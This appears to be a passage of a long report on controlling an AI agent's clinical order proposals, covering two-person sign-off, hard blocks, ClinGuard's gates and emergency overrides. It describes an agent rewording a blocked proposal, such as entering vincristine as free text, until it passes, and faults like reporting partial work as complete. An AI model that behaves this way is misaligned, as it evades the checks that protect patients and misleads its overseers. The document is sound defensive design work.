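The agent's summary gives the diagnosis, a weight of 176 kg and a rate of 3,168 units an hour. The junior doctor multiplies 176 by 18, gets 3,168 and signs. The pharmacist, working from home, reads the same summary, does the same calculation and signs. Both have confirmed that the arithmetic is correct, but neither has checked the weight.

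A pharmacist who opens the weight record instead will see "176 lb", which converts to 79.8 kg and gives a rate of 1,437 units an hour. The proposed rate is 2.2 times as high, about the number of pounds in a kilogram, so the pharmacist can probably guess that pounds were treated as kilograms. The two pharmacists could have the same training and be equally careful. For this error, the correlation between the signers is close to 1 if the second signer reads the summary and close to 0 if they open the record.

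The record would not help if somebody had typed 176 into a field marked "kg". The pharmacist would then need to compare that figure with an earlier weight or ask the nurse to weigh the patient again. The nurse might be able to tell without scales that the patient is nowhere near 176 kg.

Transfusion services face the same problem with blood groups. A proposed American standard, *Standards for out of hospital and prehospital transfusion administration services* (2024), requires two determinations of the patient's group. Staff can compare the result with previous records, or test a second sample taken at a different time, after identifying the patient again. They may retest the same sample only if an electronic system verified the patient's identity when it was taken. If the tube holds another patient's blood, retesting it will just confirm the wrong group. Similarly, a second signer can catch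 a wrong weight by weighing the patient again, but not by redoing the agent's multiplication.

ISMP also distinguishes one person's mental slip, such as a miscalculated dose, from an error caused by the surroundings, such as a confusing label. A second person will rarely make the same slip, but the label may mislead anyone who reads it. Agents probably make the second kind a larger share of errors. They can leave multiplication to ordinary code, so more of the remaining mistakes will be in the inputs, which every signer sees on the same screen. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) adds that nurses used to do a quick mental calculation to see whether a dose was reasonable, and that this habit has faded now that people assume the computer is right.

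### Where hospitals already involve two people

Hospitals can use the list in ISMP's *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024) to decide which drugs need special safeguards. According to AHRQ PSNet's *ISMP's List of High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024), ISMP drew on a survey, error reports and expert review for this edition, and added tranexamic acid injections, which reduce bleeding.

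ISMP does not recommend an independent double check for every drug on the list. It wants a few well-placed checks, because staff who have too many to do will rush them. It asks hospitals to consider four things:

- which drugs and processes would cause the greatest harm if something went wrong, with intravenous heparin, insulin, opioids and chemotherapy as examples
- what exactly the check is meant to catch
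- whether a second person is the best way to catch it
- how the check fits with other safeguards against the same error.

Intravenous heparin clearly meets the first test, but whether it meets the others depends on the error. A barcode scanner is more reliable than a colleague at catching the wrong drug or the wrong patient. ISMP thinks a second person at the bedside may be the best choice for catching a wrongly programmed pump or a mixed-up line. Software could catch many cases where pounds are confused with kilograms by refusing a weight that has no unit or that has doubled since the last admission. A second signer on the order is most useful for problems the rules did not foresee, including whether this patient should have heparin at all with a low platelet count. Low platelet counts are common on a haematology ward and make bleeding more likely.

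ISMP's advice implies that the simple minimum suggested earlier, which put every high-alert medicine in tier 3, is too broad if tier 3 always requires two signers. A hospital could keep all these medicines in tier 3 so that the tier's rules on seniority and time limits still apply, but require a second signature for only some of them.

Cancer services have the most detailed rules. *Antineoplastic Therapy Administration Safety Standards for Adult and Pediatric Oncology* (2024), by the American Society of Clinical Oncology and the Oncology Nursing Society, sets out four verifications for chemotherapy not taken by mouth. Before anyone prepares the drug, an approved staff member verifies the dose calculation and the numbers used in it. During preparation, a second clinician verifies the vials, concentration and volume. Before the drug is given, at least two clinicians independently verify the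 finished product. Two clinicians then identify the patient and check the drug and pump settings at the bedside, though one may take part by video.

ASCO's standards also address the error in Proposal B. Staff must measure and record weight in metric units, and two people must verify both the measurement and the entry before a new course of treatment. The standards are for chemotherapy, so they do not govern the heparin. But many patients on a haematology ward will have a verified weight in their chemotherapy records, and a pharmacist could compare it with the agent's figure in a few seconds.

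The two checkers can belong to different professions. The Oncology Nursing Society's *Is an independent double check with two chemotherapy competent professionals required* accepts any two people whom the hospital has found competent to prepare or give chemotherapy, such as a nurse and a pharmacist.

Adding more checks does not always catch more errors. ISMP describes a hospital reviewing whether nurses should recalculate a patient's body surface area, which determines many chemotherapy doses. The prescriber, the record software, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists might already have calculated it, while nobody has verified that the drug is due in this cycle and on this day. Another recalculation would add almost nothing, so ISMP would have nurses check the schedule instead.

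When staff check blood before a transfusion, a machine can often replace the second person. The Joint Commission's older safety goals let hospitals use either two people or one person with automated identification, such as barcode scanning. The *Blood Component Verification Job Aide* from Bloodworks Northwest, an American blood centre, still has a nurse and a second nurse or doctor go through the checks together at the bedside. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans, required two people in operating theatres even where staff scanned the barcode, because scanning was "never a substitute" for the manual check (VHA, 2005).

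The current goals are less specific. Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires at least two patient identifiers and allows barcodes to supply them, but its goal on identifying patients has no separate two-person rule for blood. Federal guidance for hospital inspectors, *A-0410* (2020), refers to state law and to policies the hospital's medical staff have approved. An American hospital therefore has to check several sources to find out whether one nurse with a scanner may start a transfusion. When two people do the check, the hospital decides who may be the second, and that person must be competent to do it, according to Joint Commission's *Transfusion Administration* (2016, last reviewed 2022).

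Experts have recommended electronic systems for checking blood at the bedside, according to *2024 bedside transfusion key points* (2024) from NHSBT, Britain's national blood service. NHSBT's *2024 bedside transfusion audit report* (2024) found that only 61 of the 168 sites that answered had one, so most still relied on people to do the checks.

Controlled drugs such as morphine are the clearest case where a second signer is needed mainly to prevent misuse. When a patient needs only part of an ampoule, hospital policies commonly require a colleague to watch the nurse discard the rest and sign for it. A colleague who signs without watching provides no protection against theft.

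The United States has a different two-person rule for electronic prescriptions of controlled drugs. One practitioner can sign a prescription alone, but it takes two people to give that practitioner permission to sign. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which polices these drugs, wanted to stop insiders from creating or altering prescriptions, so its rule prevents any single individual from granting access (DEA, 2010). In a hospital, two people approve the list of permitted prescribers and send it to a separate department, where one person enters the permissions and another activates them (eCFR, *Requirements for establishing logical access control*, text as of June 2026). In a private practice, one person enters the permission and someone registered with the DEA to prescribe controlled drugs approves it.

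The rule covers prescriptions, not doses ordered for inpatients, so it would not apply to morphine on the night ward. It is still a useful model for agents. A change that lets an agent submit active orders, or removes heparin from the two-signer list, affects every later patient, so one administrator should not be able to make it alone.

### Building the second signature into software

It is easier for software to require a second person's password than to make that person check anything. According to Patient Safety Solutions, one American medical centre changed its record software so that nurses needed a witness before they could document certain doses. This ensures that a colleague logs in, but the colleague may only glance at the screen. ISMP warns that some staff see the double check as just a second signature or fingerprint scan that lets them finish the task.

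For Proposal B, the software should turn the draft into an active order only when all of these conditions hold:

- Two different people have signed with their own credentials, and neither signature came from the agent.
- Each signer held an eligible role at the time.
- Each entered an answer before seeing the other's.
- The answers agree within a set margin.
- Both signatures apply to the same version of the proposal.
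- Neither signature has expired.

The software has to check that the two signers are different people, since a doctor who also does research may have two logins. The federal rules for prescribing software, in eCFR's *Electronic prescription application requirements*, require two-factor authentication, such as a password and a fingerprint, each time a practitioner signs for controlled drugs. The same requirement here would make it harder to sign as a colleague who had left a workstation open.

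Both signers should be able to judge the proposal. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, a federal control for changes to computer systems, calls for two people who have the skills to tell whether a change is correct and who are both accountable for it. For heparin, the first signer must be a prescriber. The second could be a pharmacist, another prescriber or a nurse trained specifically in heparin dosing. Seniority would not qualify a charge nurse who lacks that training.

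Hiding the first signer's answer from the second is not enough when an agent wrote the proposal. Even if the doctor and the pharmacist never see each other's figures, seeing "3,168 units an hour" at the top of the screen primes them both. The screen could instead name the patient, the diagnosis and the drug, link to the weight record, and leave the weight and the rate blank for each signer to fill in. If the doctor enters a rate of 1,440 and the pharmacist 1,437, the software treats these as the same answer because they are within a 5% margin. It then reveals the agent's figure, rejects the proposal and prepares a new draft at the agreed rate for both to sign.

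This removes much of the convenience of having an agent fill in the order, which is another reason to require it for only a few actions. At the very least, the second signer should not see the agent's rate before entering one.

The software may also hide who signed first, because people defer to those they see as senior or quick at arithmetic. Patient Safety Solutions doubts that this is realistic when so few people are on duty. A pharmacist on a night shift, for example, knows which doctor is covering the ward and can work out who signed first.

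Tying both signatures to one version of the order prevents the doctor from approving one rate and the pharmacist another after someone edits it. The prescribing rules are again a model, since the required details must stay on the screen while the practitioner signs, and any later change to them cancels the prescription. For heparin, a new weight or platelet count should also cancel the signatures, even if the order hasn't changed.

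Signatures should also expire. The 15-minute limit on the heparin proposal covers the wait for the second signature. Once both people have signed, the nurse might have an hour to start the drip before the order must be reviewed again. An order to stop heparin should need only one signature. ASCO applies the same logic to chemotherapy, forbidding spoken orders except to hold or stop treatment.

When the two signers disagree, neither should be able to overrule the other, whatever their rank. The right response depends on what they disagree about. If it is the patient's weight, someone should weigh the patient. If it is whether heparin is too risky for a patient with few platelets, the senior haematologist should decide after hearing both of them. The infusion waits in the meantime, and the software limits how long they have to resolve the disagreement because the clot may be growing. Averaging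 the two rates would be a mistake, since the midpoint between 3,168 and 1,437 units an hour is about 2,300, which is still far too much.

A doctor who gets a refusal should not be able to withdraw the proposal and send it to someone more agreeable. Any later signer should see that a colleague refused, but should see the colleague's figures only after entering their own. The log should keep every answer, including answers people later changed. The people who manage permissions should not also manage that log, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* recommends.

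### Signing afterwards

Hospitals also use "co-signature" for a signature that comes after the action. For example, a nurse may start treatment under a standing order, which a practitioner then authenticates. *A-0410* tells inspectors to look for this authentication. This later signature confirms that a practitioner takes responsibility for the order and may reveal that nurses are using the standing order for the wrong patients, but it cannot prevent the first dose.

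How much harm a late signature can prevent depends on the drug. At the wrong rate, the patient in Proposal B receives about 1,700 extra units an hour, so a pharmacist who spots the error after 30 minutes can prevent most of the excess. But many heparin protocols begin with a large single injection based on the same weight, and nobody can slow that injection once it has been given. Software should therefore record the late signature as a review. If it counts as the missing second approval, an audit will show that two people approved the infusion, even though only one approved it before it started.

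The same confusion can arise with the pharmacist's ordinary verification, which at night may come after the first dose. Even when it comes before, the pharmacist sees the doctor's rate already filled in and is primed to accept it. Requiring the pharmacist to sign first, with the rate left blank, would make better use of someone who has to review the order anyway.

### One qualified person at night

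Many wards have only one person at night who can sign for heparin, and some small hospitals have only one in the building. The second signer can work remotely, though. A pharmacist at home can open the weight record and calculate the rate. ASCO allows video for the last check of chemotherapy as long as one of the clinicians is on site.

Small print can be hard to read over video, so someone at the bedside should read it out. In a home-care test described by Patient Safety Solutions, people checking medicines by webcam read drug names, doses and most syringe markings with close to 100% accuracy, but their accuracy for the expiry dates on vials was only 63%.

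On the haematology ward, the doctor could ask the nurse to weigh the patient again while the software calls the pharmacist. If the pharmacist does not answer, the senior haematologist can be the second signer. A hospital with nobody on call could arrange cover with a larger one, as long as the remote signer can see the original records. A signer who saw only a photograph of the agent's summary would again be checking the proposal with the agent's conclusion already in mind.

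For blood, one nurse with a barcode scanner may be enough where policy allows it, because the main danger is giving blood to the wrong patient. A scanner would not catch the wrong heparin rate, because it would confirm only the bag and the patient, even with the pump running at more than twice the proper speed.

If no second person is available, ISMP sees some value in people rechecking their own work hours or days later, but a patient with a clot in the lung cannot wait that long. Under the federal control on dual authorisation, organisations should consider the risks of a two-person rule where safety requires an immediate response. A hospital should decide in advance which actions can go ahead on one signature, and for which patients.

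When no second signer can be reached at night, most chemotherapy can wait until morning, and heparin for a stable patient can usually wait a few more minutes while the software calls someone else. If the patient is deteriorating and nobody answers, the doctor should be able to sign alone after having the patient reweighed and entering the rate without seeing the AI agent's figure. The software should record the override and the reason for it, alert the pharmacist and request a review within the hour. If a ward needs this override every week, the hospital should pay for reliable on-call cover or acknowledge that its two-signer rule does not really apply at night.

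## Proposals that no one at the bedside can approve

It makes sense to let a doctor override the two-signer rule for heparin, because the patient may need the drug before a second signer responds. That reason doesn't apply to injecting vincristine into the spinal fluid, which no patient needs. Supporters of the third view say a proposal to give it that way should never reach a signer, because someone tired or hurried will eventually approve it.

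If a signer has probability p of wrongly approving each lethal proposal, the chance of approving at least one of n such proposals is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A signer who makes this mistake once in 100 times has about a 63% chance of approving at least one of 100 lethal proposals. Requiring a second, equally careful signer cuts the chance to about 1% if their mistakes are independent, but only to about 40% if the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5. One ward may never see 100 such proposals, but an agent running in hundreds of hospitals could produce them.

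*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a similar idea for agents in general, called an "approval gate." The gate first refuses any action on a forbidden list, then automatically approves any action on a low-risk list, and sends only the rest to a person. Because it checks the forbidden list first, it refuses an action that appears on both lists by mistake.

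### Proposal C on the night ward

The junior doctor would have good reasons to think the draft for spinal vincristine was correct. The patient is due a spinal injection, though of methotrexate. The dose is correct for vincristine, so a second signer who recalculated it would get the same figure as the agent.

A short rule can catch this by blocking every vincristine proposal unless the route is a vein. This is better than blocking only the spinal route because it also catches a blank route and the equivalent mistake of injecting the drug into the fluid spaces of the brain.

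When the agent submits the draft at 2:00, the software applies the rule and blocks the proposal. The doctor sees a notice with the reason and the name of the rule's owner, but no button to sign. Since the chemotherapy can wait until morning, the doctor has nothing to decide. The day team then finds that the agent mixed up two lines of the treatment plan, and prepares one proposal for vincristine into a vein and another for methotrexate into the spinal fluid. Both still need the usual two signatures. Someone should also check other patients' drafts for the same mix-up, because a software fault can easily recur.

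The block can't stop someone from misusing a syringe that is already at the bedside. In past accidents, staff typically picked up vincristine that a doctor had correctly ordered for a vein and injected it into the spine. Many pharmacies therefore supply it in a small infusion bag, which is hard to mistake for a spinal injection. Hospitals need this precaution whether or not they use an agent.

### What the software permits

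The table shows the states a proposal can be in and where it can go from each.

| State | Meaning | Permitted next states |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent or user is still writing it | Checking, withdrawn |
| Checking | The software is applying the mandatory rules | Awaiting signature, blocked |
| Awaiting signature | It has passed and is on the signer's list | Final check, refused, withdrawn, lapsed |
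| Final check | Everyone required has signed, and the software is applying the rules again | Approved, blocked |
| Approved | It has taken effect as an active order | Cancelled or completed, like any other order |
| Blocked | It has failed a mandatory rule | Withdrawn, replaced |
| Replaced | A user has started a new proposal based on it | None |
| Refused, withdrawn or lapsed | It is closed | None |

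A blocked proposal cannot move to "approved" or back to "awaiting signature". The user can withdraw or revise it. A revision counts as a new proposal and is checked against every rule again, because a change that satisfies one rule can break another. The user can also escalate the block to the rule's owner, but the proposal stays blocked in the meantime. The owner cannot approve the proposal either and can only correct the rule, which requires its own approvals.

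Hiding the approval button is not enough to enforce a block. A doctor may have opened the proposal before the block appeared, or may be using an old version of the phone app that still shows the button. Another program may send an approval without using a screen. The central server that stores the orders therefore has to refuse the request itself. It should apply the blocking rules before it checks who sent the request, so that the result is the same for a junior doctor, the head of haematology, a system administrator and the agent's own account. Huang and Zhou mention that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a setting that removes all its permission checks. A programmer working on a disposable copy of code may want that, but blocking rules in a hospital should have no such setting.

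The software applies the rules again at signing because the patient's data may have changed. Suppose a proposal to transfuse group A red cells passes the first check at 2:00, when the record gives the patient's group as A. At 2:10 the laboratory corrects the group to O. A doctor who signs at 2:12 may still have the old group on the screen, but the final check uses the new one and blocks the transfusion. The server should check the rules and activate the order in one step, so that no correction can arrive in between.

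The software may also be unable to apply a rule, for instance because the patient's record has no blood group. It should then show what is missing and hold the proposal back. If it reports a violation whenever data is missing, staff will learn to treat real violations as paperwork problems.

An agent that receives the reason for each block could keep changing its proposal until one passes. For example, it might enter vincristine as free text that the rule does not recognise. The software should show the signer each new version alongside the blocked one it replaces, and should stop the agent and call a person after two or three attempts.

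### An agent's proposal and a clinician's own order

Blocking an agent usually does the patient little harm, because the doctor can still write the order by hand if the rule is wrong. Blocking the doctor's own order can leave the patient without treatment until somebody finds a way around the rule, so a hospital needs much stronger reasons to do that.

Many hard stops on clinicians' orders allow exceptions. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, describes some that let the user continue after a significant extra step, such as consulting a pharmacist or specialist. Dismissible warnings are less restrictive, but clinicians dismiss many of them.

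A hospital could keep two lists. The first would hold the few actions that nobody may order, by hand or through an agent. Injecting vincristine into the spine belongs on this list, because if only the agent were blocked, a doctor could retype its draft as an order. The second would hold actions that an agent may not propose but a clinician may order, such as starting a new course of chemotherapy or stopping a ventilator. This list can be longer and more cautious, provided staff can still order these actions quickly by hand.

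A doctor can get around the second list by copying a blocked draft into a manual order, which in effect approves it. The notice should give the reason for the block without displaying a complete order to copy. The pharmacist should also be able to see that the software blocked a similar proposal a few minutes earlier.

### ClinGuard's gates and verdicts

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Duke University system that checks an AI agent's proposals before they are carried out. The system handles care coordination, not prescribing. In the paper's worked example, the agent drafts a referral to a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay, but has no permission to send it. A separate program, the sentinel, checks each draft against written rules and a frozen copy of the patient's data. People write the rules, and the sentinel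 does not learn from the agent, so its checks cannot become more lenient as the two work together.

Each proposal goes through five gates in order and stops at the first one it fails:

1. The agent must have permission to act for this patient and use this data.
2. Every claim must point to its source.
3. The action must meet the hospital's prerequisites and break none of its prohibitions.
4. The proposal must be complete and consistent.
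5. It must have a risk tier, a named human owner and any required signatures.

There are four verdicts. "Approve" lets the action proceed, and "revise" returns the draft with instructions, for instance to attach a missing form. "Veto" refuses a prohibited action, and "escalate" sends the case to a named reviewer. A veto normally comes with an escalation, so a person still sees the case. A hospital that wanted vetoes to be final would have to prevent that reviewer from releasing the proposal.

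Rules need precise definitions, which clinical language often lacks. ClinGuard, for example, treats a patient's circulation as unstable if average blood pressure stays below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes, if the patient is on a drug that supports blood pressure, or if lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply, is 4 mmol/L or more. If the blood pressure and drug data are both missing, the case goes to the senior doctor. When the system has to interpret free text, it treats any reading below a confidence cut-off, initially 0.9, as unknown, and an unknown never leads to approval.

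ClinGuard also has three levels of autonomy, which a hospital grants separately for each task and unit. At level 0, the system drafts actions but carries none out. At level 1, a person must approve each action. At level 2, the system can carry out defined, low-risk administrative actions alone. If near-misses, delays or unequal results between patient groups get worse, the system automatically drops to a lower level. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs.

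Wu and colleagues tested the sentinel by putting faults into proposals. They took 200 proposals for synthetic patients and 100 based on real, historical hospital records, and made five faulty versions of each. A fault counted as intercepted only if the right check responded to the faulty version and not to the original.

| Fault | Synthetic patients | Historical records |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 56.5% | 37.0% |
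| Invented policy reference | 99.0% | 100% |
| Step taken before its precondition | 100% | 100% |
| Out-of-date patient data | 100% | 100% |
| Partial work reported as complete | 100% | 100% |
| All faults | 91.1% of 1,000 | 87.4% of 500 |

The figures in the first row are low largely because every original proposal already lacked a required screening form, so the check often flagged both versions. Removing more material still changed the verdict from "revise" to a hard block in 95% of the synthetic cases and 91% of the historical ones.

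The near-perfect figures need just as much caution, because Wu and colleagues derived the faults from the rules that the gates enforce. The test therefore shows that the gates work as designed, but not that they cover the mistakes agents will make in practice. None of the five faults resembles Proposal C, where the action could be lethal even if the paperwork were complete.

No proposal reached approval in any of the tests, so they cannot establish how often ClinGuard would stop a good one. In the load test, the system sent all 674 proposals back for revision or to a reviewer, partly because the records lacked screening forms, insurance details and contact information. Three of the individual checks flagged none of the 200 unaltered synthetic proposals, which is encouraging, but a ward would use the whole sequence of checks. The check for required signatures was not tested because none of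 the proposals required one.

The checks typically took about a tenth of a second out of a total of 24 to 28 seconds, most of which was spent running the language model. Nobody has used ClinGuard in live care, and the connection it needs to write to a commercial health record has not been built. Wu and colleagues plan a trial at Duke in which units would switch from usual care to ClinGuard at randomly chosen times, starting at level 0. Three of them are inventors on a patent application for the methods, so results from an independent team would also be useful.

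ClinGuard authorises nothing if it cannot confirm a rule's version or write to its log. That is a sensible default for an agent, but staff must be able to continue their work manually when the checking system fails.

### Preconditions signed by separate sources

A list of forbidden actions protects patients only from the dangers its writers anticipated. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes refusing every designated high-risk action unless independent sources confirm that its preconditions hold.

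The agent first declares its proposed action and receives a unique identifier and a list of the evidence it needs. For a prescription, it might need statements from the health record, a drug-interaction service and a register of prescribing licences. Each source checks one condition and returns a digitally signed statement with the identifier and an expiry time. A central program then checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, confirms that no statement is missing and applies a fixed policy. The agent collects the statements but cannot forge them, because it does not have the sources' signing keys.

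This could stop Proposal C even if nobody had written a rule about vincristine. Suppose the policy allowed an injection only if the pharmacy's drug database listed the drug as suitable for that route. The database would not list vincristine for spinal injection, so the proposal would fail.

The method helps with Proposal B only if the weight in the health record is right. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a signature proves who made a statement, not that it is true. The expiry time limits how old the evidence can be, but a patient's condition can change before the evidence expires.

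Refusing by default also means that omissions in the policy can block legitimate actions. Salfeld-Nebgen's sample policy requires the patient to be at least 18, so a children's hospital that copied it would refuse every prescription from the agent. The method also takes time, because several services have to respond before each action, and it cannot stop an agent from reaching a harmful goal through steps that are each legitimate. It is a proof of concept that uses prescribing only as an illustration.

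A hospital could combine ClinGuard with signed preconditions, requiring signed evidence for a few dangerous actions and using ordinary rules for the rest. Neither design determines which actions to block, and a trial in Philadelphia shows how hard that choice can be.

### What happened when a hospital blocked a drug pair

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, who led the trial, called this one of the very few drug interactions known to matter, according to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system and medical school. The combination therefore looked like a good candidate for a block.

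In a trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In the first, the software blocked the second drug with a "nearly hard stop" that clinicians could get past only by certifying, in a deliberately inconvenient way, that the patient needed both drugs. The second group had the hospitals' usual system, which relied on a pharmacist to intervene. Clinicians gave the desired response, not reordering the drug within ten minutes, after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the first group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the second.

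The university's review board, which protects research participants, at first rejected the study because the block seemed so certain to work that denying it to the other group would be unethical. The board later ended the trial after about six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. Penn Medicine reports that none of them was harmed, though the researchers considered the delays clinically important.

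Under the main measure, a block counted as a success if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if the drug was an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed. The trial may therefore have counted some of the four delays as desired responses.

At the usual system's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have led to the desired response, so the block changed roughly 85 more orders, or about 21 for each delayed patient. The number of changed orders isn't enough to judge whether the block was worthwhile. It would be if several of those 85 patients would otherwise have had a serious bleed, but not if a pharmacist would have adjusted the warfarin dose and watched them closely.

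Other studies of alerts report better results, but many have weak designs. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a systematic review of 69 studies, found that 58 reported better prescribing. The proportion was lower in randomised trials (8 of 13) than in other designs (50 of 56), which suggests that weaker designs may overstate the benefit. Only 11 studies reported on patients' health, and seven of those found a benefit. Alerts about drug interactions improved prescribing in 5 of the 10 studies where reviewers could isolate their effect, compared with 6 of 7 for alerts about dose ranges. Most of the alerts did not block anything, so the review provides little evidence about hard stops.

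Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) reviewed hard stops in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* and described them as increasingly common but sometimes problematic. According to TechTarget, one study in their review linked clinicians' acceptance of hard stops to how rarely they appeared. Powers and colleagues also warned that hard stops are more likely to have unintended effects when designers do not test them with users. Both points favour keeping the list of blocks short.

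### Which actions to block

The Philadelphia trial suggests asking how often a patient needs the action that a rule would block. Let q be the proportion of blocked proposals where the patient needs the action. Let a be the chance that staff would otherwise have let a harmful proposal through, H the average harm when they do, and D the average harm from delaying a needed action. A block does more good than harm when:

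(1 − q)·a·H > q·D

The case for blocking weakens as the other checks improve. Suppose 5% of the patients need the action and H and D are equal. If staff would approve 10% of the harmful proposals, the left side is 0.095H and the right side is 0.05H, so the block is worthwhile. If a good pharmacist reduces that 10% to 4%, the left side falls to 0.038H and the block does more harm than good.

When q is zero, the right side is also zero. The block can then only help, however good the other checks are, apart from the work of maintaining the rule. So a simple test for blocking an action outright is that no patient could benefit from it.

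Spinal vincristine passes the test. Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole fails because about 300 patients a year at two Penn hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The table applies the test to these and four other actions.

| Action | Could any patient benefit? | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Vincristine by any route except a vein | No | Block for everyone |
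| Red cells of an incompatible ABO group | No | Block for everyone |
| A heparin rate based on a weight with no unit | No, because the rate may be wrong by a factor of two | Block until someone supplies the unit |
| Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Yes | Have a pharmacist call the prescriber |
| A very large dose of insulin | Yes, in poisoning with certain heart drugs | Require a second signer |
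| A paralysing drug for a patient who is not on a ventilator | Yes, just before a doctor inserts a breathing tube | Restrict where staff can get it and require an extra check |

The heparin rule blocks only the rate, since blocking the drug itself would be absurd, and supplying the unit takes a few seconds.

The wording of each rule has to pass the test too. Extending the vincristine rule to its whole drug family as a precaution would block a legitimate treatment, because a related drug, vinorelbine, also comes as capsules.

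This test is arguably too strict. A rule that saved 50 patients and seriously delayed one would fail it, even though the formula might strongly favour the block. Such a rule could still apply to an agent's proposals, since the doctor can order the treatment by hand. For clinicians' own orders, requiring a pharmacist's call or a second signer would keep much of the benefit while still allowing the exceptional patient to be treated.

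The test also relies on what a committee can imagine. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960, and many doctors then would have seen no future use for it. Haematologists now use it to treat myeloma, a blood cancer. Every block, even one that looks permanent, should therefore have a review date.

### Emergency overrides and the Vanderbilt death

Most dangerous actions fail this test because an unusual order may be the right one in an emergency, when nobody may have time to explain why. Hospitals need overrides for the same reason. A death at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville shows what can go wrong when staff use them.

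In December 2017, a doctor there prescribed the sedative Versed for a 75-year-old patient's scan. Her nurse went to an automated dispensing cabinet, a locked cupboard that releases drugs when staff select them on a screen. The nurse could not find Versed because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She switched to the override function, typed "VE" and selected vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She missed several warnings, gave the drug and left the patient unmonitored. The patient died the next day. In 2022 a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide and neglect, and a judge sentenced her to probation.

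Supporters of blocking can point out that the nurse got past the warnings, and that a cabinet that refused to release vecuronium would have prevented the death. But staff need vecuronium within seconds when they have to put a patient on a ventilator, and waiting for approval could kill that patient. A rule against releasing it for anyone not already on a ventilator would block the drug in those emergencies.

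A narrower safeguard might have worked. The patient had an order for midazolam and none for vecuronium, and nobody was trying to insert a breathing tube. Before releasing a paralysing drug without an order, the cabinet could have displayed a prompt asking whether a team was there to support the patient's breathing. Vanderbilt could also have kept the drug out of general cabinets and stocked it in sealed emergency kits. Even a search that recognised "Versed" as midazolam would probably have led the nurse to the right drug.

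The nurse later told Tennessee's nursing board that staff used overrides every day. When staff routinely use an emergency function to get ordinary drugs, its use is no longer a sign that something unusual is happening. An emergency override should therefore cover one action for one patient, expire within minutes and require the user to confirm the drug by name. It should remove the wait for a second signer but keep the other checks, such as scanning the drug's barcode.

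An agent should have no access to emergency overrides, because in an emergency a clinician is already at the bedside and can give the order. Actions on the list that nobody may order need no override either, since by definition they would not help in any emergency. If a clinician finds an emergency in which one would help, the rule against it is wrong, and the hospital needs someone on call who can suspend that rule.

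### Showing that a block does more good than harm

Before a rule blocks anything, the hospital can run it silently for a few months and record which orders it would have stopped. Clinicians who did not write the rule can then judge how many of the affected patients needed the treatment. Wu and colleagues propose a similar trial period for ClinGuard and suggest a few hundred cases for each task and unit as a working minimum.

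They also require three sets of test cases for every rule: proposals it must catch, legitimate ones it must let through, and ones with too little information to decide. After each change to a rule, the hospital also runs it on stored cases. Someone must review any newly blocked case, and a named person must approve any newly allowed one. For vincristine, the legitimate cases should include every way the hospital's software records an injection into a vein, because an unfamiliar abbreviation could otherwise delay correct treatment.

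Finding no harm in a small sample proves little. If reviewers look at n blocked orders and find none that the patient needed, the true proportion of needed orders could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 300 orders, that upper limit is 1%. The Philadelphia trial had four delays in 194 alerts, or about 2%. At that rate, researchers would have had roughly a one in three chance of seeing no delays in 50 alerts.

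Once the block is live, the hospital should measure benefits and harms in the same patients. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for AHRQ, the American federal agency that studies healthcare quality, covers errors, injuries from drugs, overrides and unintended consequences. For warfarin and the antibiotic, a trial could compare a block with a pharmacist's call. It could count serious bleeds, untreated infections and clots, and measure the time to the first needed dose and how often doctors got round the rule.

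No hospital could run such a trial for spinal vincristine, because the rule might not fire once in ten years. The evidence for blocking these orders is the drug's effect on the nervous system and the deaths from past spinal injections. Because the rule fires so rarely, a hospital might not notice if it stopped working. After every update, the hospital should therefore submit a dummy order for spinal vincristine to a test copy of the system and confirm that the server refuses it.

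## The case for fewer human signatures

Blocking removes the few proposals that nobody should approve, but most of what an agent proposes on a ward is routine. Supporters of the fourth view would let software carry out more routine actions without human approval once it has a good enough record.

The argument for fewer signatures starts with clinicians' time. Suppose a charge nurse spends 30 seconds on each of 10,000 proposed moves between ordinary beds and refuses 20 of them. The reviews take about 83 hours, or just over four hours per refusal. If a nurse and a porter need half an hour to reverse a bad move, reversing all 20 would take 20 staff hours, so the hospital would do better to skip the reviews and correct the mistakes. But four hours would be worth spending if each refusal stopped a double dose of heparin. A low refusal rate is therefore a reason to drop the signature only if the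 errors are mild. A low rate may also mean that the signer has stopped reading, so someone should recheck a sample of the approved proposals before the signature is dropped.

Waiting for a signature can also harm patients. Medical Economics (2026) cites a projected U.S. shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036, and survey data showing that new patients in big cities wait about 26 days on average for an appointment. Someone who runs out of a blood thinner during such a wait could have a stroke.

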